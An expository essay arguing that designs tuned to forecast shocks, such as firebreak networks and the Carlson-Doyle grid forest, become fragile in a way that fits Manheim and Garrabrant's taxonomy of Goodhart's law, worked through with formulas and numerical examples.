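# Tuning a system to expected shocks as a case of Goodhart's law

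## Tuned designs, proxies and Goodhart's law

Tuning a system to expected shocks means choosing the design that does best against the shocks its designer forecasts. A shock is a damaging event from outside the system, such as a fire, a flood or a run on a bank; control engineers call it a disturbance. Systems tuned this way often do badly when other shocks arrive. This fragility may be a case of Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from monetary policy that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people try to use it for control.

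Wildfire planning provides an example. A fuel break is a strip of land where crews thin the vegetation so that firefighters can stop a fire along it. The four national forests of Southern California have a network of 2,341 fuel breaks, about 5,000 kilometres in total, and maintaining them all is expensive. In *An optimization model to prioritize fuel treatments*, Nguyen, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe a program they wrote to pick which ones to maintain on a limited budget. They started from 259,654 simulated fires, generated by a simulator set up with the region's last 15 years of fire records, and kept the 53,906 that touched the network. The program then searched for the set of fuel breaks that would keep the largest total area from burning. In the best cases, mostly at small budgets, its choices did 28 times as well as a simple ranking of fuel breaks by merit. When the budget was small,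 it chose fuel breaks in the San Bernardino and Cleveland forests first, and Nguyen and colleagues suppose this is because more of the simulated fires met the network there.

A fuelbreak plan for part of Alberta is similarly based on past conditions. In *Evaluating fuelbreak strategies for compartmentalizing a fire-prone forest landscape in Alberta, Canada*, Yemshanov, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated 60,000 fire years, using weather from 2017 to 2019 and placing ignitions according to historical lightning strikes and distance from roads. They made the breaks 2.15 kilometres wide, which they estimated was enough to stop wind-blown embers from fires as intense as those at 99.9% of the burned locations in the simulation.

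Real fires can exceed such margins. *Effectiveness of firebreaks* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of fuel-free strips and natural barriers, describes a 2023 Canadian fire that crossed Okanagan Lake, nearly 3 kilometres of water, and advanced towards Kelowna. The landscape was different, so that fire does not test the Alberta plan. But the review found that breaches remain common in extreme fires and that simulators often model embers poorly.

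### The claim in symbols

Write $x$ for a design (here, a set of strips to clear), $s$ for a shock (a fire) and $L(x,s)$ for the loss when design $x$ meets shock $s$. The designer has to assume some probabilities for the shocks. Call these the modelled distribution, $Q$. The shocks that really come follow the actual distribution, $P$. Each distribution gives every design an average loss:

$$J_Q(x) = E_Q[L(x,s)], \qquad J_P(x) = E_P[L(x,s)]$$

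The designer cares about the actual cost, $J_P$, but chooses the tuned design by minimizing the modelled cost, $J_Q$.

An example with invented numbers shows how modelled and actual losses can differ. A forest has a northern and a southern half, and the budget covers either one long firebreak in the south or a short one in each half. With the long break, a southern fire causes a loss of 10 and a northern fire a loss of 100. With the two short breaks, a fire in either half causes a loss of 40. If the records put 90% of fires in the south, the long break has a modelled average loss of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 per fire, against 40 for the short breaks, so it is the tuned design. But if only 30% of future fires start in the south, the long break's actual average loss is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 73, while the short breaks' is still 40. The long break does better as long as more than two-thirds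 of fires start in the south, so the forecast can be fairly inaccurate without making the long break the wrong choice.

The claim at issue is that $J_Q$ is a proxy for $J_P$, and that the fragility of tuned designs results from optimizing a proxy hard. A proxy is a quantity that people optimize because they cannot optimize their goal directly. Nobody can minimize $J_P$ directly because nobody knows $P$ in advance.

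*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target under some reference conditions does not establish that the choice which maximizes the proxy also maximizes the target. This does not imply that every proxy becomes harmful under optimization pressure. The paper compares two quantities in a fixed environment, whereas $J_Q$ and $J_P$ average the same loss over two different environments. Much of the disagreement about the claim is about whether this difference matters.

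Few authors have explicitly described tuning a system to expected shocks as a case of Goodhart's law. Carlson and Doyle (1998), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, gave the best-known account of systems that are robust to the shocks they were designed for and fragile to others, but they do not mention Goodhart. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) comes closer in its discussion of AI benchmarks, which treats Goodhart's law and poor performance under changed conditions as parts of one problem. The argument for firebreaks, banks or power grids is largely a reconstruction that combines results about tuned designs with a separate literature on proxies.

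### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's law began as a joke about an equation that failed. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls joining the Bank of England in 1968, where he worked on estimating the demand for money, using an equation that predicts how much money people and firms will hold from things like income, prices and interest rates. The 1970 estimates looked stable, and the Bank used them to argue for a change of policy. If higher interest rates reliably reduced the demand for money, the Bank could manage money through interest rates instead of direct limits on lending. It made this change in 1971.

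The equation for broad money failed within a couple of years. Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted new versions to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. For M3, the broad measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits, the forecasts were too low in nine quarters, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, the narrow measure, only two of the ten errors were that large. Hacche attributed the failure mainly to the 1971 reform. Banks had begun to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which made broad money more attractive to hold than it had been in the period used to fit the equation.

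In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart calls the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". He stated his law in a footnote: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the best-known version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

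Goodhart had noticed something narrower than either sentence describes. In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have damaged these relationships anyway. The surprise was that, in most countries, the worst breakdown came in whichever measure of money the central bank had targeted. All the measures in a country went through the same shocks, so the shocks alone do not explain why the targeted one fared worst. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), cites later work across several developed economies that also found that the targeted measure behaved differently from the others.

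Luck may have played some part. Central banks picked the measure with the steadiest record, and the steadiest record in any group is partly due to chance. That would explain why this measure did worse than expected, but not why it did worse than the measures they had passed over.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where "optimization causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between the optimizer's goal and the proxy for it. A relationship that fails during optimization for an unrelated reason does not qualify.

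In their basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal $G$ but can only see a metric $M$, and so admits only options where $M$ is at least some threshold $c$. A higher $c$ means more optimization pressure. High values are good here, so a cost like $J_Q$ enters with a minus sign. They distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

*Regressional Goodhart* can arise from noise alone, as in the simple model $M = G + \text{noise}$. An option with a very high $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and a positive noise term. If $G$ and the noise are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, an option with $M = 10$ has an expected $G$ of 5. The standard example is basketball, where height helps, but a random seven-footer will probably play worse than a shorter professional.

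Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure. An online reply to the scheme, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that it isn't Goodhart's law, because height is as good a guide among very tall players as it was before, so the relationship hasn't collapsed. Manheim answered that later work either admits such objections or addresses them. The objection is a good one for the simple model, where a higher score still means a higher expected value, but it is weaker when the errors can be very large. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which the outcome depends on how often the goal and the error take extreme values, which is described by the tails of their distributions. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimization stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier by comparison, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

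*Extremal Goodhart* happens when selection moves the system into states unlike those where people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. In model insufficiency, one of its two forms, the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough in the observed range. The proxy $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus an error that varies with the state. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a curve fitted with too few terms because the missing ones were small in the data. As an invented numerical example, suppose the true benefit of a measure at strength $w$ is $w - 0.01w^2$, and all the data come from strengths up to 5. The squared term never exceeds 0.25 in that range, so the straight line $w$ fits well. At a strength of 100, the line predicts a benefit of 100, but the true benefit is zero.

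The other form, change of regime, can occur even when the relationship fitted to the observed region is exactly right, because a different relationship holds elsewhere. For example, $G = M + b_1$ while $M$ is at or below some boundary $a$, and $G = M + b_2$ above it. Wind speed is related to height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned at low altitude fails for anyone who keeps climbing in search of stronger wind. Gauges can produce the same effect if they read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance, because a reading at the top of the scale then corresponds to more damage than the usual relationship predicts.

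*Causal Goodhart* arises when the regulator acts on the system, whereas the variants above require only selection among its states. In the simplest model, the regulator sets $M$ alone, as when a teacher alters the grades, and $M$ then carries no information about $G$. The regulator can also act on a common cause of $M$ and $G$, or on a link in the chain between them. Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example is closer to the problem of shocks. A planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many in one area that they change the wind enough to invalidate the model. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without any uncertainty or mistake about the original relationship, which was correct until the windmills were built.

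*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other agents with their own goals. Sometimes the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive, which is modelled as adding the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal. The agent then finds some neglected factor that raises the metric without serving the regulator's purpose. The example is the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people started farming cobras to collect the payments. Agents can also exploit a metric without any incentive. Suppose the regulator's metric is $M_R = G_R + X$, with $X$ as likely to be negative as positive, and an agent with goal $G_A$ selects in advance for high values of $G_A \cdot X$. This doesn't raise the average $G_A$ over all options. But the regulator then selects for high $M_R$, which favours high $X$, and because the agent has already selected for high $G_A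 \cdot X$, the remaining options tend to have high $G_A$ as well.

### Wrong losses and wrong forecasts

Two more terms distinguish the ways a designer's target can be wrong. One is reward misspecification, an error in the stated objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI training, defines it as a proxy reward that doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. For a tuned design, this means a wrong $L$. Nguyen and colleagues ran the Southern California program with two objectives. One counted all the land kept from burning. The other counted only land where houses meet wild vegetation, which moved the chosen strips towards the edges of the forests. An agency that cared about houses but entered total area would maintain the wrong strips even if it had forecast every fire perfectly.

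Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was designed or trained for and those it faces in use. The loss is correct, but $P$ differs from $Q$. In the firebreak case, the agency has specified the objective it actually holds, but the next decade's fires start in other places or burn hotter than those of the past 15 years. *Why machines will still not rule the world* points out that a good score on a fixed sample from a fixed distribution cannot, by construction, show how well a system will perform once the distribution changes.

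The border between the two depends partly on how we define a shock. A simulator that models embers badly gives the wrong $Q$ if a shock is the whole course of a fire, embers included, but the wrong $L$ if a shock is only an ignition and the weather on the day.

There are at least three ways to interpret the failure of a tuned design. It may be a Goodhart effect, in which $J_Q$ is a proxy like any other and searching for the design with the lowest $J_Q$ widens the gap between $J_Q$ and $J_P$. Or the comparison with Goodhart's law may group together different failures that only look alike, since a designer with the right goal and a wrong forecast has made a different mistake from one who aimed at the wrong goal. Or the design may change its own shocks, so that $P$ depends on $x$, much as the windmills changed the wind and the Bank of England's reform changed what British banks did with deposits.

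## How a forest tuned to expected fires becomes fragile

The best-known model of a tuned design is a forest on a grid. Carlson and Doyle took it from percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies when scattered occupied sites form connected regions. The model leaves out almost everything about real fires, but it specifies exactly what the designer forecasts, which layouts are possible and how much each fire destroys.

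### The forest on a grid

The grid has 32 rows and 32 columns, and each of its 1,024 sites holds either a tree or nothing. One spark lands somewhere. If it lands on an empty site, nothing burns. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads to the trees directly above, below and beside it, then to their neighbours, until the whole connected cluster has burned. Empty sites stop the fire, so an unbroken line of them works as a firebreak. The yield $Y$ is the fraction of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark might land. If $\rho$ is the density of trees before the spark and $B$ is the average fraction of the grid that burns, then

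$$Y = \rho - B.$$

Adding a tree raises $\rho$, but it may also join two clusters and so raise $B$. If the loss is the fraction of the grid without trees at the end, maximizing the expected yield is the same as minimizing $J_Q$.

Suppose first that nobody designs the layout and each site gets a tree with the same probability. While trees are sparse, the clusters are small, a fire burns almost nothing and the yield is close to the density. On a large grid this changes abruptly at a density of about 59%, when a single cluster first stretches from one side to the other. If that cluster covers a fraction $P_\infty$ of the grid, a spark hits it with probability $P_\infty$ and then burns a fraction $P_\infty$, so the average loss is $P_\infty^2$. Adding trees beyond this density lowers the yield, and a full forest yields zero because any spark burns all of it. Random planting on a large grid can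 therefore yield at most about 0.59.

A designer can do much better with a forecast of where sparks will land. Carlson and Doyle assumed that the probability of a spark falls away from the top left corner like the tail of a Gaussian, or bell curve. With the constants they chose, a spark is more than $10^{20}$ times as likely at the top left corner as at the bottom right.

They searched for good layouts in two ways. In the first, they filled the grid with trees, allowed only straight horizontal and vertical firebreaks, and looked for the best number and positions. In the second, they started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always on the site that left the highest expected yield. The second method compares at most 1,024 sites per step, so it covers only a tiny share of the possible layouts, but it still reached yields above 0.9.

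Unlike random forests, the resulting forests consist of compact patches of trees enclosed by unbroken lines of empty sites. The lines are close together near the top left, where the designer expects sparks, and far apart elsewhere, so the patches range from very small to very large. Under the forecast, the large patches add little to the expected loss because a spark almost never lands in them.

Fire sizes in these forests follow a power law, at least among the larger fires. Each time the size doubles, for example, the number of fires at least that large falls by the same factor. Very large fires are therefore much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Carlson and Doyle chose a Gaussian forecast partly to show that the power law comes from the design, since nothing in the sparks resembles one.

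### When the sparks move

Carlson and Doyle found that when sparks fall evenly over a forest designed for a Gaussian distribution of sparks, the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size. A spark is then ten times as likely to land in a patch with ten times the area, so the largest patches burn the most often, although the designer left them large because they would hardly ever burn under the expected distribution.

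Random layouts do not have this problem. Every part of a random forest is statistically like every other part, so the distribution of fire sizes is the same wherever the sparks fall. Random planting still isn't a sensible precaution, because when sparks fell as forecast, its fires were larger on average than those in any of the designed forests, even though it had the fewest trees.

Carlson and Doyle's letter reports how the fire sizes change but not how much yield the designed forest loses. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) measured this kind of loss on a larger grid, 128 sites on each side. They split the grid into equal square plots, each with an owner who laid it out to maximize its yield minus the cost of planting. A single owner of the whole grid is equivalent to Carlson and Doyle's designer. Every owner planned for lightning centred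 on the top left corner of the grid. Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the centre to a random place, recorded how the forest performed, and averaged the results over 30 to 80 such moves.

The single owner's forest was much more fragile than forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners. The single owner had put most of the firebreaks near the expected lightning and planted nearly everything else. When there were many owners, those with plots far from the expected lightning also cut firebreaks, because each wanted protection from fires that started on a neighbour's land. These extra breaks reduced the forest's total yield when lightning struck where expected, but they were useful when it struck elsewhere. With up to about 256 owners, the total yield under the forecast stayed fairly close to the single owner's across a wide range of settings.

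These owners all trusted the same forecast, and the extra robustness was a side effect of each caring only about their own trees. This robustness disappears when every site has its own owner and planting is free, because practically everyone plants, no firebreaks remain and almost any spark burns the entire forest.

### How large a patch should be

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, replaced the grid with a continuous forest of total area 1 so that they could find the best layout with calculus. At a point where the forecast density of sparks is $p$, inside a patch of area $s$, a spark burns the whole patch, so the expected burn per unit of land is $ps$.

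Smaller patches burn less but need more firebreak. The perimeter of a patch grows with the square root of its area, so the cost of enclosing it is $2ag\sqrt{s}$, where $a$ is the cost of a unit length of firebreak and $g$ is a constant that depends on the shape. Dividing by the area gives $2ag/\sqrt{s}$ per unit of land. At each point, then, the designer wants the patch size that minimizes

$$ps + \frac{2ag}{\sqrt{s}}.$$

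Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $p = ag\,s^{-3/2}$, or $s = (ag/p)^{2/3}$. The same argument in $d$ dimensions gives the general result:

$$s = \left[\frac{ag}{p}\right]^{d/(d+1)}$$

Patches should be smaller where sparks are more likely and larger where each metre of firebreak takes up more land, but their area should change less than proportionally. Where the forecast has eight times as many sparks, the patches should have a quarter of the area, which still leaves twice the expected burn per unit of land. The designer keeps adding firebreak in each place until the next metre takes up as much land as it saves, and this does not make all parts of the forest equally safe. At the optimum, firebreaks take up twice as much land as the average fire burns.

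If sparks are forecast to be a thousand times rarer in one area than in another, the patches in the quieter area should be a hundred times as large. This is a good decision if the forecast is right, but if sparks turn out to be equally common in both areas, each fire in the supposedly quiet one burns a hundred times as much land. The formula also puts no limit on patch size as $p$ approaches zero, so a designer who thinks an area will never see a spark won't build any firebreaks inside it.

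### A forecast for two regions

The loss from a wrong forecast is easier to calculate without the geometry. In *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, Doyle and Carlson (2000) describe a simpler problem with several categories of shock, each with a probability $p_i$. The designer divides a fixed amount of protection among the categories. The more protection $r_i$ a category gets, the smaller the loss $l_i$ when that shock comes.

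Consider a forest with two regions, a busy one and a quiet one. The forecast puts 99% of shocks in the busy region and 1% in the quiet one, so $Q = (0.99, 0.01)$. A shock in region $i$ causes a loss of $1/r_i$, and the two amounts of protection add up to 1. The designer minimizes

$$J_Q = \frac{0.99}{r_1} + \frac{0.01}{r_2}, \qquad r_1 + r_2 = 1.$$

A little extra protection in region $i$ reduces the expected loss at the rate $p_i/r_i^2$. If this rate were higher in one region, moving protection there would reduce the loss further, so the two rates are equal at the best split. That makes $r_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. The square roots of 0.99 and 0.01 are about 0.995 and 0.1, and scaling them to sum to 1 gives $r_1 \approx 0.909$ and $r_2 \approx 0.091$. The busy region has 99 times as many forecast shocks as the other region but gets only about ten times as much protection.

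With this split, a shock causes a loss of 1.10 in the busy region and 10.95 in the quiet one. The modelled average loss is 0.99 × 1.10 + 0.01 × 10.95, or about 1.20. An even split loses 2.00 in either region, so tuning reduces the average loss by 40% if the forecast is right. If shocks are equally likely in both regions, the tuned design loses an average of (1.10 + 10.95)/2, or about 6.03, while the even split still loses 2.00.

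The table gives the average cost for different true shares of shocks in the quiet region. The last column gives the cost of the design that would be best if the designer knew the true share.

| Actual share of shocks in the quiet region | Tuned design | Even split | Best design for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as forecast) | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 2% | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| 5% | 1.59 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
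| 9.1% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 6.03 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Small forecast errors hardly matter. If shocks in the quiet region are twice as common as forecast, the tuned design's average cost is only about 0.02 higher than that of the best possible design. The tuned design does better than the even split until the quiet region's share of shocks passes about 9.1%, nine times the forecast. This threshold equals the quiet region's share of the protection, because when each region's share of shocks matches its share of protection, each contributes exactly 1 to the average cost, and the total is 2, the same as for the even split.

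A more lopsided forecast makes tuning to it riskier. Suppose the designer expects only one shock in 10,000 to hit the quiet region. The best split now gives that region about 1% of the protection. The modelled loss falls only from 1.20 to 1.02, but a shock in the quiet region causes a loss of 101, and if shocks are equally likely in both regions, the average loss is about 51. The even split is better if the quiet region gets more than about 1% of shocks. Even spending the whole budget on one region leaves a loss of 1 there, so the modelled loss can never go below 1. The designer can therefore gain at most 1.00 over the even split, but there is no limit to how much worse than the even split the result can be.

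Doyle and Carlson draw the same lesson about their general model. A designer who uses the wrong probabilities puts protection in the wrong places, and the harm can be worst for shocks with a small $p_i$, since those get the least protection. They write that the more specialized the allocation, "the greater the performance, but also potentially the greater the risk".

Optimizing against a forecast makes a design fragile to changes in the shocks only if the forecast gives the designer a reason to protect some places much less than others. A designer who expects shocks to be equally likely in both regions will choose the even split. That design is just as tuned as the other, but its average cost is 2.00 whatever the actual distribution is. The same is true of the forest on a grid. For a uniform forecast, the best layout has patches of equal size, and moving the sparks around leaves the average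 fire size unchanged.

### Predicted and measured fires

Carlson and Doyle warn that their grid is "at best remotely connected with forest management", and one of its unrealistic features affects fragility. Manning, Carlson and Doyle point out in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that a firebreak across a grid with $N$ sites on each side uses $N$ of the $N^2$ sites, which is about 3% when $N$ is 32 but only 0.03% when $N$ is 3,200. As the grid grows, the designer can therefore divide it into tiny patches while giving up almost none of its sites. The yield then approaches 1 for any distribution of sparks, so the designer doesn't need to rely on a forecast of where they will land. The trade-off in the model depends on protection being scarce, as it is in a real forest, where crews have to cut firebreaks and keep clearing them. Later versions of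 the model account for this work or limit the total amount of firebreak.

The model predicts the slope of the power law for fire sizes. If the number of fires of size $l$ or larger is proportional to $l^{-\alpha}$, a graph with logarithmic scales shows a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Newman and colleagues derived $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$ for a Gaussian forecast in $d$ dimensions, which is 3/2 for a two-dimensional forest, and their simulations on a 128 by 128 grid agreed. Carlson and Doyle's simulations had given an $\alpha$ of about 1. Newman and colleagues were not certain why, but suspected that the earlier simulations had too few data points. For real forest fires, the measured $\alpha$ is about 1/2.

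Raising the size threshold a hundredfold makes fires of at least that size 1,000 times rarer if the exponent is 3/2, but only ten times rarer if it is 1/2.

The simpler model with a budget of protection does match the records. For a forest, Doyle and Carlson assumed that the loss falls with the square of the protection, which gives an exponent of $1/d$, or 1/2. This exponent fitted the sizes of 4,284 fires that burned on US Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995. The difference in fit is puzzling because both models give the same best layout, with patch areas proportional to $p^{-2/3}$.

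Manning and colleagues traced the disagreement to how the models convert a forest's layout into a count of fires. Newman and colleagues' derivation treats patch size as varying smoothly from place to place, which is reasonable if firebreaks are dense and patches small. When firebreaks are scarce, the size jumps from one large patch to the next. Manning and colleagues studied a forest on a line ($d = 1$), where both cases can occur together, and found an exponent of 2 among the small fires, which is $1 + 1/d$, and 1 among the large ones, which is $1/d$. But the lower exponent depends on having enough data to fill the gaps between the few large sizes, which a record pooling many separately tuned forests might provide. The theory can therefore fit the measured value, but it needs an extra assumption about the records.

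A model's fit to fire records does not show that anything tuned the forests. In *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005) found exponents near 1/2 in fire catalogues from Alaska, Australia and the western United States. In Los Padres National Forest in California, the 15 largest of about 800 fires accounted for half the area burned over 85 years. They then simulated 500 years of fires in the nearby Santa Monica Mountains, with realistic terrain, vegetation and weather but no optimization. Apart from the two largest fires, the simulated sizes followed the Los Padres record almost exactly.

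Moritz and colleagues suggest that natural selection and feedback between fire and vegetation may have organized these landscapes over thousands of years, though they say their results do not prove it. Doyle and Carlson had already observed that the exponent seems to be about the same in fire records from before people intervened. If a similar distribution of fires appears whether or not there is a designer, and even in a simulation that optimizes nothing, that distribution is weak evidence about design.

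When Moritz and colleagues made a non-native annual grass the usual fuel in their simulation for the first few years after a fire, fires spread more easily and the grass took over more land. Eventually most fires burned nearly the whole landscape, and large fires were far more common than in the realistic runs. Nobody had designed the landscape, so this shows only that a new kind of fuel can upset an established pattern of fires.

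The claim that tuned designs are fragile therefore rests mostly on the mathematics of the models. The two-region result follows from the assumptions by a few lines of algebra, whatever the slope for real fires. We would need evidence from real cases to know how often designers face forecasts this lopsided, and how wrong those forecasts are.

### Three kinds of fragility

Carlson and Doyle list "hypersensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations" as a single feature of highly optimized systems. Newman and colleagues add rare disasters, which can happen even when the system has no flaws and the shocks are the expected kind. It helps to distinguish construction errors, changed shocks and rare disasters because the first two involve different mistakes and the third can occur without any mistake.

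A tuned design can suffer rare large losses even when the forecast is exactly right. In the two-region example, one shock in a hundred causes a loss of 10.95, more than five times the loss under the even split. Newman and colleagues argue that this alone makes it unwise to maximize average yield. They compare it to a classic gambling problem in which the strategy that maximizes total return leads to certain ruin, and they develop a risk-averse version of the forest model. But $P$ equals $Q$ here, so the actual average loss equals the modelled one. If the result still seems unacceptable, the designer must care more about disasters than their weight in the average reflects. In that case the mistake is in the loss $L$, which is a form of reward misspecification.

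Distribution shift causes the jump from 1.20 to 6.03 in the two-region example. It is the only one of these problems that is a gap between $J_Q$ and $J_P$ for the same design. Familiar shocks may come with unexpected frequency, as when lightning moves to another part of the grid, or the shocks may be of a kind the designer never considered. Doyle and Carlson mention new viruses and invasive species, against which the existing protection may not work at all. Splitting the budget evenly would have helped with the familiar shocks, but no split helps if the protection doesn't work.

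Even when the forecast and the loss function are right, a flaw that makes the forest differ from its design can cause large losses. The firebreaks on the grid are only one site wide, so a tree growing on one of those sites lets fire through. Suppose a patch of 5 trees that catches one spark in ten borders a patch of 200 trees that hardly ever catches one. Fires that start in the small patch burn an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 trees per spark. A single extra tree that bridges the firebreak raises this to 0.1 × 206 = 20.6. According to Carlson and Doyle, small changes like this make no difference to the distribution of fire sizes in a random forest. They note that a designer can guard against flaws by giving up some yield, which often means backing off from the peak.

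Many of Carlson and Doyle's examples from outside the model are cases of this last problem. They cite bugs in network software, the crash of the Ariane 5 rocket and the effects of altering a single gene. Since these are faults or changes inside a system, they are poor evidence that systems fail because their designers misjudged outside shocks.

The problems can also occur separately. A forest tuned to uniform sparks has patches of equal size, so it has no rare giant fires and its average loss doesn't depend on where the sparks land. But its firebreaks are still only one site wide, so a single tree in the wrong place still joins two patches.

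## The case that this fragility is a Goodhart effect

Suppose the designer of the two-region forest reaches the tuned design in small steps. The forecast puts 99% of shocks in the busy region, but the two regions actually get equal shares. The busy region starts with a tenth of the protection. At each step the designer moves a little more there from the quiet region, stopping when no further move would lower the modelled cost.

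| Share of protection in the busy region | Modelled cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.91 | 5.56 |
| 0.3 | 3.31 | 2.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.45 | 2.38 |
| 0.8 | 1.29 | 3.13 |
| 0.909 | 1.20 | 6.03 |

Up to the even split, every step lowers both the modelled cost, which falls from 9.91 to 2.00, and the actual cost, which falls from 5.56 to 2.00. A designer who checked progress against real losses up to that point would find the model a good guide. After that, the modelled cost keeps falling, to 1.20, while the actual cost climbs to 6.03, higher than where it started. The last steps raise the actual cost the most and lower the modelled cost the least. Between 0.8 and 0.909, the modelled cost falls by 0.09 and the actual cost rises by 2.90.

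This matches Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, in which optimization makes the relationship between proxy and goal collapse. Ranking designs by modelled cost puts them in the correct order below the even split, but reverses the correct order between the even split and the tuned design.

It looks like an extremal Goodhart effect, because the search carries the design into a region where the modelled cost no longer tracks the actual one. Of the two forms of extremal Goodhart, it fits model insufficiency better than a change of regime. A single formula gives the gap between the costs at every split:

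$$J_P - J_Q = 0.49\left(\frac{1}{r_2} - \frac{1}{r_1}\right)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares of protection in the busy and quiet regions, and 0.49 is the forecast's error, 49 percentage points. The error is the same at every split, but it matters more when the quiet region has less protection. With 90% of the protection there, a shock to the quiet region causes a loss of only 1.11, so it matters little if such shocks are more common than forecast. With 9%, the loss is 10.95, and their frequency matters a lot. The curve fitted with too few terms failed in a similar way, because the missing term was small in the range of the data and large outside it.

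Nothing special happens at the even split, so there is no boundary between regimes. The unexpected shocks are not a change of regime either, because Manheim and Garrabrant use that term for a boundary that selection crosses. In this example, shocks are equally common in both regions from the start, whatever the designer does.

The fit with model insufficiency isn't perfect either. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a relationship that is approximately accurate in the initial region, but at the first split in the table the modelled cost is too high by 4.36. That error is nearly as large as the one at the tuned design, where the modelled cost is too low by 4.83. The model does give the correct direction of improvement at the start.

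A wrong forecast is not enough by itself to produce improvement followed by decline. The pattern also depends on where the designer begins and which way the forecast is wrong. If the designer begins at the even split, the actual cost rises from the first step. If shocks in the quiet region are rarer than forecast, say one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the predicted and actual costs both fall all the way to the tuned design, which then does better than the model predicted (1.11 against 1.20). The actual cost falls and then rises only if the designer passes the best split for the actual shocks on the way to the best split for the forecast.

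### A wrong forecast as a wrong loss

A more general argument for treating this fragility as a Goodhart effect comes from a line of algebra. Multiply and divide the actual probability of each shock, $P(s)$, by its forecast probability, $Q(s)$:

$$J_P(x) = \sum_s P(s)\,L(x,s) = \sum_s Q(s)\,\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,L(x,s) = E_Q[\,w(s)\,L(x,s)\,], \qquad w(s) = \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

If shocks vary continuously, $w$ is the ratio of the two probability densities, $dP/dQ$. The only condition is that $P$ assigns no probability where $Q$ assigns none, so that the ratio is defined for every shock that can happen.

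The left-hand side is the actual cost for a designer who has the right loss but the wrong forecast. The right-hand side is the actual cost for a second designer, whose forecast is right but whose true loss is $wL$. If the second designer enters $L$ by mistake, both minimize the same modelled cost, $E_Q[L]$, and end up with the same actual cost. An error in the distribution is therefore equivalent to an error in the loss.

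In the two-region example, $w$ is 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, for the busy region and 0.5/0.01, or 50, for the quiet one. A second, hypothetical agency correctly forecasts 99% and 1%. Its quiet region contains a town, and it considers a given loss there 99 times as bad as the same loss in the busy region, so its true weights are about 0.505 and 50. But it measures losses by burned area and forgets to apply the weights. It follows the same path through the table as the first agency, chooses the same design and ends up with the same 6.03.

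The second agency's failure is an ordinary case of optimizing a measure that leaves out much of what matters. Every number is the same for the first agency, so any result that depends only on how the proxy and the goal vary across designs must hold for both agencies. Manheim and Garrabrant define the extremal variant of Goodhart's law in those terms, and the theorems on heavy-tailed error concern only the joint distribution of a proxy and a goal. Neither the definition nor the theorems require the gap between proxy and goal to come from a badly written objective.

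Some philosophers already use "proxy" broadly enough to include forecasts. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes. One kind of proxy Neth lists is an unweighted sum, $x + y$, that replaces $\alpha x + \beta y$ because the weights are unknown. An average loss is also a weighted sum, with the probabilities of the shocks as its weights, so a designer who has the wrong probabilities is using much the same kind of proxy. Neth does not draw this connection, and mostly sets uncertainty aside.

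The algebra guarantees that an equivalent loss exists, even if no one would hold it. If sparks fall evenly over Carlson and Doyle's forest, the equivalent designer has to care more than $10^{20}$ times as much about fires that start in the neglected corner as about those that start in the opposite one, and no forester does. The equivalence describes how losses vary across designs and shouldn't be read as an account of the designer's mistake.

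### What choices reveal about forecasts and values

Decision theorists have long known a version of this identity as a problem in inferring people's beliefs from their choices. Savage showed in 1954 that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, we can describe them as maximizing expected utility with a unique set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique, and so can be read as the person's beliefs, only if we assume that each outcome is equally valuable in every state of the world, which is often unrealistic. Money, for example, may be worth more or less to someone when they are ill than when they are healthy.

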